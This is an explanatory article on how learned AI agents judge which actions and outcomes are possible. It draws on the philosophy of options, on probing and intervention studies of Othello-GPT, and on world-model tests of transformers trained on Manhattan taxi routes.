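# How learned AI agents judge which actions and outcomes are possible, and how such judgements can be examined

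## What it means for an agent to judge something possible

An artificial agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A learned agent is one that acquired its way of choosing through training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A possibility judgement is an agent's verdict that it can take a certain action or that a certain outcome can come about. The agent may state this verdict in words, hold it in its internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output), or only behave as if it held it. Researchers study these judgements to find out what the agent has learned about its world. Philosophers have long debated the closely related questions of what an agent's options are and whether the agent's own beliefs determine them.

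### A robot at a locked door

Suppose a delivery robot carries a parcel to an office and finds the door locked. Asking whether it "can" deliver the parcel involves four separate questions.

Do the rules permit it? The building manager may forbid robots to enter offices after six in the evening. That rule does nothing to the wheels or the lock. (In a board game the rules settle which moves exist at all, so there this question does most of the work.)

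A reachable outcome is a state that some sequence of available actions can bring about. If the robot can drive to the front desk, pick up a key, drive back and turn the lock, then "parcel inside the office" is reachable, even though no single action achieves it.

The delivery is feasible for this robot if the robot can make it with the means it has now. It would not be feasible if the desk were sixty metres away and the battery had enough charge for only forty, or if the battery were full but the robot had never learned to turn a key. We could include the battery charge in the description of the starting state, and reachability would then already cover it. The missing skill is harder to include in this way, because some sequence of motor commands would turn the key, but nothing the robot has learned produces that sequence. So reachability depends on the environment and the available actions,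 while feasibility also depends on what the particular agent knows how to do.

Whether an outcome is reachable is a separate question from how likely it is. Suppose the key is at the desk nine times in ten, and the gripper opens the lock eight times in ten. If the two are independent, the plan works with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An outcome with a chance of one in a thousand is reachable too, although in ordinary speech people use "impossible" for very small chances as well as for none. The distinction between unlikely and impossible also applies to language models.

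The answers to these questions can easily differ. At seven in the evening, when the robot has a full battery and a key in its gripper, the delivery is feasible and likely, but forbidden. Anyone who claims that an agent "knows what is possible" therefore needs to say which question it answers correctly.

A policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that maps what an agent has observed, and its goal if it takes one as input, to its next action. For example, a robot's policy might take a camera image and a destination and return a motor command. A transition probability, usually written P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. If a door is locked, the probability that pushing it leads to an open door is about zero.

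A world model is information in an agent that can be used to predict the effects of actions. Some engineers give an agent a separate component for this, such as a network that predicts the next camera image. Many agents have no such component, and whatever they have learned about the effects of actions is spread through the same network that picks the actions. Researchers call this an implicit model and have to infer it from the network's activations or the agent's choices.

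Researchers can examine a policy's activations with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the door in front of the robot is locked. If the probe does well on doors it has not seen before, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can extract, but the policy may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can intervene by changing the activations so that, for example, the probe outputs "unlocked" while the camera still shows a locked door. They then check whether the robot's behaviour changes as predicted.

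### "Could" as a label in a search

*Possibility and Could-ness*, a blog post by Yudkowsky (2008), tries to explain "could" without relying on "can" or "possible" by looking at simple planning programs. The programmer specifies an initial state, a goal state and a set of actions that turn one state into another. In forward chaining, the program starts from the initial state, START, applies the available actions, adds the resulting states to a collection, and repeats this from each of those states. Every state in the collection has the label "reachable from START". Once the goal has this label, the program has a plan.

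A planner labels an outcome reachable if a chain of reachable steps leads to it. For example, someone who knows how to get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows how to get from San Jose to Berkeley. The planner must start by labelling its own basic actions reachable, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky proposes that "I could do X" expresses what running such a search is like from the inside. On his view, the speaker has found a chain of actions that would lead to X if the speaker wanted to take them.

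A planner can rule out a state by reasoning as well as by trying and failing to reach it. One example is the task of covering a board of 24 cells with 12 dominoes. If the cells are coloured grey and yellow so that neighbouring cells always differ, every domino must cover one cell of each colour. A board with unequal numbers of grey and yellow cells therefore has no covering. This argument applies to all placements at once, so the planner doesn't have to try them. Similarly, when examining a trained network, one cannot assume that it searched for an outcome it correctly rejects.

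The "if I wanted" clause reconciles this account with determinism. A person at the edge of a cliff could jump, because jumping is one of their basic actions. It may also be physically impossible that they will jump, because the state of their brain rules out choosing to. Yudkowsky takes both statements to be true. He also distinguishes this "could" from one that expresses a small probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which does not mean that I could have one whenever I liked. Both senses apply to the robot at the door. It could ram the door, in that it would do so if its policy issued the command, and it could lose a wheel, in that there is a small chance of this happening.

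But what does a planner compute when it asks what would happen after an action that it is not going to take? If the robot's program is deterministic, then given this camera image it will wait, and ramming the door will not happen. Yet it has to fill in that line of the comparison somehow before it can settle on waiting. Salamon, in *Decision theory*, takes up this puzzle with a method from Judea Pearl, who models the world as a network of causal variables. To evaluate an alternative, one sets a variable by hand, ignores whatever normally determines it, leaves the other probabilities alone and computes the result. Would more people have gone to the beach last Wednesday if it had been sunny? Set the weather to "sunny", disregard the season, and read off the number of beach-goers. (This surgery is on a model of the world. An intervention in the sense introduced above is on the activations of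 a network.)

Anyone using the method must choose whether to set the agent's action, the circuitry that produces the action, or the output of the abstract algorithm that the circuitry runs. This choice affects what an agent does in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize behind. Salamon shows that an agent that sets its action treats the contents of the box as fixed, so it takes both the box and the smaller prize. An agent that sets its circuitry takes only the closed box, because the same circuitry also led to the prediction. Two agents can therefore agree on which actions they could take but disagree about what would follow from them.

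*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a procedure that looks for the best action by searching for proofs of the form "if the agent does this, the outcome is that", starting with the best outcomes. In one example, the procedure analyses a program that always outputs Low, in a setting where High, Med and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program does not output Med. In standard logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so one can also prove that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3 (or anything else). If the search looks at Med before High, it will wrongly name Med as the best action. Soares and Fallenstein note that this problem affects only some uses of the procedure and does not arise when the procedure analyses itself. Still, the example shows that a reasoner that does not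 distinguish "will not happen" from "cannot happen" can no longer sensibly assess the alternatives it rejects.

A commenter posting as Scott Aaronson raised the main objection to the search account under Yudkowsky's post. He observed that planners list very few alternatives, especially if they are clever. No one's planner lists jumping off a cliff in a clown suit, yet people regard this as possible. On the search account, a slow, exhaustive algorithm would also have more possible choices than an efficient one, which is absurd. He suggested speaking instead of a space of states that does not depend on the algorithm searching through it.

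The post had challenged readers to describe the physical difference between a table with three apples where there could be a fourth and one where there could not. Another commenter, Tom McCabe, proposed a table wired to explosives that go off when anyone adds weight. That difference is in the table itself and does not depend on who, if anyone, is searching.

I think the objection defeats the account as a theory of what is possible, but not as a theory of one kind of judgement.

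The planner's label can differ from what the robot can actually do. The planner may label the delivery reachable when it is not, because someone has taken the key home. It may also fail to label a reachable outcome because its search never considered the intercom. McCabe's table example concerns a fact about transitions, that the action "add an apple" has no chance of leading to four apples on the table. Experimenters would do well to adopt his qualification that "could" makes sense only once one has fixed which starting conditions may vary. The table cannot hold a fourth apple as long as nobody disables the detonator. Similarly, one can mark an agent's judgement right or wrong only after settling the starting state and the available actions.

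### The options an agent has and the options it believes it has

Decision theory, the theory of rational choice, has run into the same gap between label and fact. Its standard rule tells an agent to pick whatever has the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) · U(Oᵢ)

Here the Oᵢ are the possible outcomes, U(Oᵢ) is how much the agent values each, and P(Oᵢ | A) is how probable the agent takes each to be, given A. But we can put anything in place of A. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) points out that "someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" has a very high expected utility, but there is no sense in which anybody ought now to bring it about, because it is not an option. We therefore need a list of the agent's options before we can use the theory to rank them.

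Hedden puts three constraints on what counts as an option for an agent. The agent must be able to do it (the ability constraint) and must believe that she is able to do it (the belief constraint). Any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must also have the same options (the supervenience constraint).

Hedden's main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden denies that she ought to ford it. If "ford the creek" is one of her options, the formula ignores the risk of failure, because fording includes getting across, so the probability that she tries and fails, given that she fords the creek, is zero. Suppose, for illustration, that getting across is worth 10 to her, being swept away −100 and turning back 0, and that she gives herself a 70% chance of getting across. "Ford the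 creek" then scores 10, while "try to ford the creek" scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23. A robot makes the same mistake if its list of actions includes "open the door" rather than "push".

Twin Jane has the same beliefs and desires as Jane but, unlike Jane, lacks the strength to ford the creek. If options were abilities, the twins would have different options, and neither could tell from her beliefs and desires which options she had. If options were whatever an agent believes she can do, Twin Jane might have the option of doing something she cannot do. Hedden concludes that options are decisions. He thinks both twins can decide to ford the creek, and that this decision is what should be evaluated.

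This does not quite work, according to Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*. For any agent there might be a mental duplicate whom an unseen bus will flatten in the next instant. The duplicate has no time to carry out anything, even a decision, so by the ability constraint the duplicate has no options. By the supervenience constraint, the original agent has no options that the duplicate lacks. It follows that no ordinary agent ever has any options. Since that is plainly false, one of the two constraints has to go, and Koon gives up supervenience. What an agent can do depends partly on the world, and no amount of information about its mental state will settle it. (The belief constraint has not fared well either. Koon reports that Hedden later dropped it, having found no way round the objection that decision theory cannot accommodate uncertainty about one's own options.)

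Koon's paper gives two conditions that together would make an agent's believed options match its real ones perfectly, and these are probably the paper's most useful part for studying learned agents. Self-intimation requires the agent to believe in every option it has, so overlooking the intercom violates it. Infallibility requires every option the agent believes in to be real, so an agent that counts on a key that is gone violates it. Only an agent with perfect foresight can meet both conditions.

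*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) gives an example with both failures at once. An agent believes that its options are A and B, when they are actually A and C, and both B and C are better than A. A theory of rational choice should not predict C, since the agent has no idea that C is available, or B, since B is not in the agent's power. Suppose the agent is the robot, A is waiting, B is going through a door that it wrongly believes is unlocked, and C is calling someone on the intercom. The robot would most likely drive up to the door and stop against it, which is none of the three. It chooses from the options it believes it has, but the result depends on whether the door is actually unlocked.

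Schwarz's own remedy, which is close to how engineers already set up artificial agents, is to define options so that they carry no information about the world that the agent might have wrong. Each control state the agent can enter (for a simple robot, each motor command) gets a bare tag, and the agent assigns probabilities to what happens when it selects that tag. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.2 to something preventing it from moving left when it sends that command, such as a glass wall or a slippery floor. Selecting the tag is then a gamble with a 0.8 chance of moving left and a 0.2 chance of staying put. If the robot learns that the floor is probably slippery, both chances might become 0.5. The robot can learn these probabilities by observing what follows each command. In artificial intelligence, the resulting set of conditional probabilities is called a transition model.

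On this picture, there is little to dispute about what belongs on the list (a command might occasionally be blocked, but Schwarz sets such cases aside). The possibility judgement is now in the transition probabilities. This suits most learned agents fairly well, because their networks have a fixed set of outputs and the interesting errors are about what those outputs cause.

It also helps with another commenter's complaint about the search account, that if "could" means "would, if it wanted to", then Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. Schwarz compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. Which way the hiker turns depends on their beliefs and desires, even if those are themselves fully determined. The person who falls will hit the ground whatever they believe or desire, and Mars's position likewise doesn't depend on beliefs or desires.

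### Why an untaken action is hard to read

Suppose the robot has stood at many locked doors and has never used the intercom. This behaviour doesn't show whether the robot judges the intercom useless, judges that it works but takes too long, or has never taken it into account.

*Options as mentalia* is a 2026 conference abstract on exactly this sort of omission in people.

*Options as mentalia* treats options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves. Becoming a doctor may therefore be missing from someone's options either because they can picture it but judge it infeasible for a person like them, or because they lack the information to picture it at all. The abstract also disputes the economists' notion of revealed preference, on which choices show what people prefer. An economist who infers from sales figures that readers prefer best-sellers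 has to assume that the readers compared all the books. Similarly, someone choosing a restaurant may not know half the restaurants in town, so choosing one doesn't show that they prefer it to those they don't know.

A little arithmetic shows why "judged impossible" and "judged worse" are so hard to separate. Let an agent take an action only if p × V exceeds a cost c, where p is the probability of success as the agent judges it and V is the value of success to the agent. Let c be 5. An agent with p = 0.01 and V = 100 gets a product of 1 and declines. So does an agent with p = 0.5 and V = 2. One of them regards the action as nearly hopeless, while the other gives it even odds and does not care much about the prize. Watching them decline a thousand times more will not help. Multiplying both prizes by ten will not help either, since both products rise to 10 and both agents act. What does help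 is to know or fix the value: if V is 100 for both, the products are 1 and 50, and only one agent acts. (Fixing the goal of a goal-following agent exploits this.)

An agent may also fail to take an action because it never considered doing so. A larger prize or a more reliable intercom will then make no difference until something, such as a demonstration, leads the agent to consider the action. For a learned policy, it is not obvious what "considering" an action means. A network that maps images straight to motor commands may not compare options at all, and it may neglect the intercom because touching one never earned a reward in training. A robot may also leave alone a door it could easily open because it has learned to obey a rule about office hours.

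Even an action that an agent takes can leave unclear what it judged possible. Schwarz's *What are our options? (again)* describes Bob, who presses a button that he correctly suspects is a light switch. His finger moves the same way whether he chose to press the button or chose to press it if and only if it is a light switch. He might well intend the second in a game that rewards pressing light switches and nothing else.

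### Asking, reading and watching

There are three ways to find out what an agent judges possible. The first is to ask it, if it has language. This takes little effort and allows precise questions, such as whether an outcome is impossible or only unlikely. But the answer is another output of the agent's policy, and training may have shaped what the agent says about an action separately from what it does. The second is to examine the agent's internals with probes and interventions, which works for agents without language but requires access to the network and a guess about what to look for. The third is to watch its choices. This works for any agent, but unless the experimenter controls the goal and the alternatives, it is unclear whether the agent avoided an action because it judged the action impossible or because it preferred another.

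A judgement obtained by any method can be checked for accuracy, meaning whether it matches the facts of the environment. It can also be checked separately for agreement with behaviour, meaning whether the agent acts as it would if it held that judgement, accurate or not.

Checking whether a judgement is accurate requires knowing the facts, which is easy in a board game and hard in an office building. If the judgement is a probability, it also takes more than one trial. When a robot estimates a 72% chance of success, one failure doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, but succeeding in only 100 of 1,000 attempts does. Checking whether a judgement agrees with the agent's behaviour requires an assumption about the agent's goal, because a judgement about a door doesn't imply any particular movement unless the agent has a goal. The agent doesn't have to reason explicitly. Schwarz makes the corresponding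 point about decision theory, which concerns how well a choice fits the agent's goals and information, regardless of the agent's thought process.

An agent can pass either check and fail the other. A probe might read "locked" from the robot's activations with 98% accuracy while the robot keeps driving into locked doors, because its policy doesn't use that information. Another robot might take every door with a green sign to be unlocked and confidently drive at all of them. Its behaviour would agree perfectly with its judgement, even though the judgement is often false.

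Good performance can also mislead. A robot may stop at every locked door in a building because each lock has a red light and the robot has learned only to stop at red lights. An observer who only watches will conclude that the robot judges whether doors are locked. But an observer who moves the lights to the unlocked doors will see the robot stop there and drive into the locked ones.

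## Legal moves in a model trained on Othello games

Judgements about what is possible are easy to check in a board game. The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict Othello moves only from lists of earlier moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it in *Emergent World Representations* to test whether such a network learns only correlations between moves or also tracks the state of the board.

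### Why a list of moves is not enough

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black goes first. A move is legal if the new disc lands on an empty square and traps at least one unbroken line of opposing discs, in any of the eight directions, between itself and another disc of the same colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

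Letters name the rows and numbers name the columns. White starts on D5 and E4, and Black on D4 and E5. Black opens at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against Black's disc on E5, so D5 turns black. White can reply at C6, which traps D5 along the diagonal that ends at E4, so D5 turns white again. The record of this game is "C5, C6". It doesn't include D5, although that disc has changed colour twice and its colour affects which moves Black can make next. Black can now play D6 because it traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on D4, but D6 would trap nothing if D5 had stayed black.

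So a program that sees only the record of moves has to work out who holds each square. It could use rough cues (nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves), but these won't get it to near-perfect accuracy. It also can't store an answer for every record, because there are too many possible games.

### How often the model predicts a legal move

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. For each move in the record, it holds a vector of 512 numbers, and each of its eight layers adds to that vector. It outputs a probability for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. Li and colleagues did not build in the rules, or even the fact that C4 and D4 are neighbours.

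The researchers trained one version of the model on 20 million synthetic games, made of random legal moves, and another on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. They then gave each version part of an unfamiliar game and checked whether the move it rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

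To rule out memorisation, the team removed every game that opened with C5 from the synthetic training set, which cut away a quarter of the tree of possible games. The retrained model still made only 0.02% errors. (It may have met some of the same boards by other routes, but it had not seen the same lists of moves.)

The random games also remove a difficulty seen with the robot and the intercom, where "judged impossible" and "judged worse" are hard to tell apart. When every legal move is equally likely, a good predictor should give low probabilities only to illegal moves. Championship players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so a low probability from the championship version could reflect either. Most later work, and everything below unless otherwise stated, concerns the synthetic version.

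Checking only whether the model's top-rated move is legal is a lenient test. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the model gives to all illegal moves and found that the total is small early in the game but grows, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the model's top-rated move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall, but in 98.67% of those just after a player had missed a turn. The game record does not mark missed turns.

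### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, had an error rate above 20% at every layer. Its error rate on an untrained network was 27 to 29%, so training the network had made little difference. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The team concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board in a nonlinear form.

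Earlier linear probes did poorly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. With these labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most about 75% for black and white. After Black opens at C5, for instance, it is White's turn, so E4 is "mine" and the four black discs are "yours". The labels swap on the next turn. In hindsight these labels make sense, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players and mentions only one's own discs and the opponent's.

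A nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that the probe in the 2022 study, not the model, worked out the board. The poor score on the untrained network is evidence against this, since even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The linear result is stronger evidence, because a weighted sum can compute very little and yet it reads the board almost perfectly.

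Garg compared the probes with a baseline that uses which player placed a disc on each square, and how long ago, but doesn't compute flips. This baseline gets 80% of squares right. Garg's own linear probe for black and white got 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline gets 81% and the linear probe 99%, which Garg estimates closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The nonlinear probe for black and white closes only 45%. Both estimates are probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original study did. The evidence that the model tracks the board therefore comes mainly from the 2023 labels, "mine" and "yours".

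Training a separate linear probe for every square may still miss some of the organisation in the model's representation of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, which a collection of separate probes does not reflect.

All of these probes recover the board state, so finding the legal moves still requires applying the rules. Cao and colleagues instead trained probes to detect whether a move is legal. They sorted illegal moves into those onto an occupied square, those that trap no discs, and those that would be legal if it were the other player's turn. Linear probes on the model's activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of illegal move from each other. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly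 opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83 (−1 would be exactly opposite).

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next, but this worked much less well. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not edit the directions their probes found, so their work does not show whether the model uses those directions.

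### Flipping one encoded disc

Researchers have applied that test to the encoded board itself. For example, after Black opens at C5, Black holds C5, D4, D5 and E5, White holds E4, and it is White's turn. An experimenter could then change the activations so that the probe reads D5 as white, without changing the record of moves. If the model computes legal moves from the encoded board, its predictions should change as follows.

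| White's move | Real board (D5 black) | Edited board (D5 white) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | legal, traps D4 | legal, traps D4 |
| E6 | legal, traps E5 | legal, traps E5 |
| C6 | legal, traps D5 | illegal |
| B5 | illegal | legal, traps C5 |
| D3 | illegal | legal, traps D4 |
| F5 | illegal | legal, traps E5 |

C6 is no longer legal because the only disc it would trap now belongs to White. The three new moves all use D5 as the far end of a line. A model that ignored the edit and still predicted C4, C6 and E6 would make four errors, by including C6 and omitting the three new moves.

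Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 positions. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for one square changed to the new colour, then looked at the model's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They counted illegal moves in this set and legal moves missing from it as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its predictions from before the edit were scored against the edited boards.

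Getting this result required edits to five successive layers. If only one layer was edited, the next could restore the original disc because it still had access to information from before the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the model's running vector to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while other computations already use it. Researchers may therefore be able to read the board from one layer but need to edit several to control it.

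Nanda and colleagues replaced the step-by-step adjustment with a single addition. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they shifted each layer's activations along the probe's "mine" direction, which left 0.10 errors on average. Shifting the activations towards "empty" removed a disc and left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit. The predicted moves therefore agree with the encoded board even when that board contradicts the moves in the model's input.

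### A board computed from many small rules

Othello-GPT can't replay a game from its record one move at a time, as a person with a board would, because a game can have 60 moves and the model has only eight layers in which to carry out successive steps.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) looked for the rules the model uses to track the board. One rule, found in the first two layers, effectively shifts the model's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if someone has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule is often right, but it also fires when B4 or C4 is "mine". In those cases later layers correct the error, and the model takes longer to settle on the right state. Across many games, the encoded state of a square changed back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if the model were adding up many fallible rules.

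The model seems to get from the board to legal moves in a similar way. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found single neurons that respond almost exactly when the board contains one of a small group of these patterns, all of which make the same move legal. In three of the later layers, such neurons covered about three-quarters of all patterns. When the team switched off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, while the probabilities for other squares changed by 0.03%. Switching them off in the last layer instead raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15%. The team suspects that these last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, because training on random games rewards giving every legal move the same chance.

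This interim report does not rule out that the model also learned one compact algorithm. A commenter questioned whether such an algorithm can be distinguished from a collection of separate rules. An ordinary program that uses nested loops to check legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a machine performed them all at once, an observer would see only many seemingly unrelated tests. On this view, the important question is whether the rules share a short description. A later post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, gives some reason to think that many of them do. Its flipping rules follow one template, in which a given number of "mine" discs lie in a given direction, end at a "yours" disc, and must be flipped.

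Local rules would also explain why, from about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves could be read at an earlier layer than the complete board. If the model first computed the board and then the legal moves, the board should be readable first. In this half of the game, filled squares increasingly outnumber empty ones and any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simple cue such as "empty and surrounded" may be enough. Yet the model still uses its internal board late in the game. When the team edited that board in positions after move 30, the model made an average of 0.112 errors in predicting the legal moves for the edited board, against 1.988 without the edit. The model therefore apparently uses more than one method to judge which moves are legal.

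The model may encode the whole board, including many squares that make no difference to the next move, partly because those squares matter later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a normally trained Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward the computation at one move for helping with later predictions. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic model. However, that model also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so some of the difference may come from its being a worse model.

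### From a readable board to a world model

In the Othello studies, "world model" usually means a representation of the current board. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in the sense defined earlier, for a model that predicts the effects of actions, and proves that certain goal-following agents must have one. Othello-GPT must account for the effects of past moves to represent the current board correctly, and Nanda and colleagues could read from its activations which discs the latest move had flipped. But the intervention experiments tested only which moves became legal. Nobody had the model choose one of the new moves and then tested whether it encoded the resulting board correctly.

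Richens and colleagues also make two objections to the way researchers find world models inside networks. The first is that whoever trains a probe decides in advance what it should look for, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together. The Othello work shows how much the result depends on the researcher's labels. Researchers missed the linear encoding for a year because they trained linear probes to classify discs as "black" or "white" instead of "mine" or "yours".

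This leaves more doubt about the form of the representation than about whether the information is there. Random weights and Garg's baseline both give scores far below the linear probe's, so the labels alone can't explain its score. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and aligned their board features without supervised probes. They report up to 99% accuracy for this alignment and a high similarity between the features that different models learned, which is hard to attribute to a single probe.

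Richens and colleagues raise the second objection, which concerns interventions, in a footnote. In the D5 example, the experimenter changes the encoded disc and expects the model to switch to moves that suit the new board. This amounts to expecting competent behaviour under a change to the world. Earlier work by two of the researchers had shown that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings. They argue that requiring this behaviour as proof of a world model risks being circular, because it comes close to assuming that the agent has one.

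The best reply comes from boards that no legal game could produce, where a model that had only learned which moves tend to follow familiar positions would have no basis for its predictions. Li and colleagues tested a second set of 1,000 positions, all of this kind, and the edited model made 0.06 errors on average, against 2.59 without the edit. The edited board in the D5 example is also unreachable. It has five discs, so only one move has been made. That move must have turned a white disc black, leaving four black discs and one white, but the edited board has three black and two white.

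The experiment could have failed, since the model might have kept to its old moves or produced nonsense, and the experimenters did not need to assume otherwise to run the test. The circularity charge therefore fails against the modest claim that Othello-GPT uses its encoded board to predict legal moves. It has more force against the claim that Othello-GPT has a complete model of the game. An unreachable board still consists of familiar short lines of discs, and a collection of local rules can handle those without representing how the whole position could have arisen. Separate tests also show that a model may lack a coherent picture of the game even when its next move is legal and its encoded board is readable. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which a model trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board.

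### A predictor with no goal of winning

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to continue records of games and did not reward it for winning. For the version trained on synthetic games, the ideal output gives every legal move the same probability, whether the move is good or bad.

The two versions differ in which squares affect their predictions. Li and colleagues edited the squares one at a time and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In the synthetic version, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. If a move trapped two lines, editing one of them left the move legal, since one trapped line is enough. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, which fits with its predicting the moves of experts, who look at the whole board. Even this version only predicts what experts would play, and has no goal of its own that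 might lead it to pass over a legal move.

Othello-GPT is useful for studying legality but poorly suited to studying most other kinds of possibility. It predicts single moves, and the experiments did not test whether it could tell if a position ten moves ahead was reachable. They also cannot show whether a model would use what it encodes about the board to achieve a goal.

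## Valid turns and a false street map in a model of taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to Othello-GPT on routes through Manhattan, each with a starting point and a destination. The turns the networks produced were almost always ones a taxi could take. But when the researchers drew the street map implied by those turns, it contained streets that do not exist.

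### Learning a city from directions

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each leading from one intersection to the next in one of eight compass directions. Each training example lists an origin, a destination, the turns between them (such as "N, NE, E") and an end marker, but no coordinates or names of the intersections along the way.

Records of real taxi rides give only the pickup and drop-off points, so the team generated three training sets of routes and trained separate models on each. The first set contains 2.9 million shortest paths. The second contains 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after adding imaginary traffic to the streets. The third contains 91 million random walks, which start anywhere and follow random streets.

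All three models produced valid routes for 96 to 99% of the unfamiliar origin-destination pairs in a test set. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection from each model's last layer with at least 91% accuracy. By the measures that the first Othello studies used, all three models had learned their environment well.

### What a single next step leaves untested

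Getting the next step right can take very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will choose a legal one in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards can allow the same moves until a column fills up on one of them, many moves later.

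The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. They take the idea from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about machines with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the smallest machine that accepts a given set of input sequences, two sequences lead to the same state if, and only if, exactly the same continuations are acceptable after both. Researchers can use this to find out which histories a model treats as the same situation, without looking inside it. For the taxi, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

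The compression test starts with two routes of equal length that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The model continues the first route 30 times, using only turns it gives a probability above 1%. The researchers then feed it the second route, and the pair passes only if every turn in those continuations still has a probability above 1%.

The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states. The researchers list the shortest continuations that the street map allows after the first route but not after the second. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that also exist on the map.

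### A town with four intersections

Suppose a town has four intersections at the corners of a square: A in the southwest, B in the southeast, C in the northeast and D in the northwest. Two-way streets run along the sides. A taxi leaves A, drives to C and has to return to A. It can reach C by going east and then north, through B, or north and then east, through D. At C it may turn south or west, and both lead home in two moves. Now suppose a model gives these probabilities at C:

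| Route so far | South | West |
|---|---|---|
| East, north (through B) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| North, east (through D) | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The model then continues "south, west" after the first route and "west, south" after the second. Every turn is legal and the taxi always gets home by a shortest path. But with a threshold of 1%, the model's output implies that C has no street to the west if the taxi came through B, and no street to the south if it came through D. No map with a single intersection at C fits both implications. The compression test detects this because the model accepts "south, west" after one route and rejects it after the other.

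A program could produce the same behaviour without a map by reversing the turns it has made so far. On two-way streets, this always gives legal turns and leads back to the start.

### How the taxi models scored

| Training routes | Top-rated turn is legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
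| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model trained on shortest paths can be expected to give low probabilities to legal turns that lengthen the trip, which probably lowers its distinction recall. This explains poor compression scores less well. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so a preference for short trips should favour the same continuations for both.

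The random-walk model passes the compression test every time when the continuations are one turn long, but only half the time in the full test. Such a strict test should produce some drop. If each turn independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, the probability that 30 continuations of 60 turns each will all pass is 0.999^1800, or about 17%.

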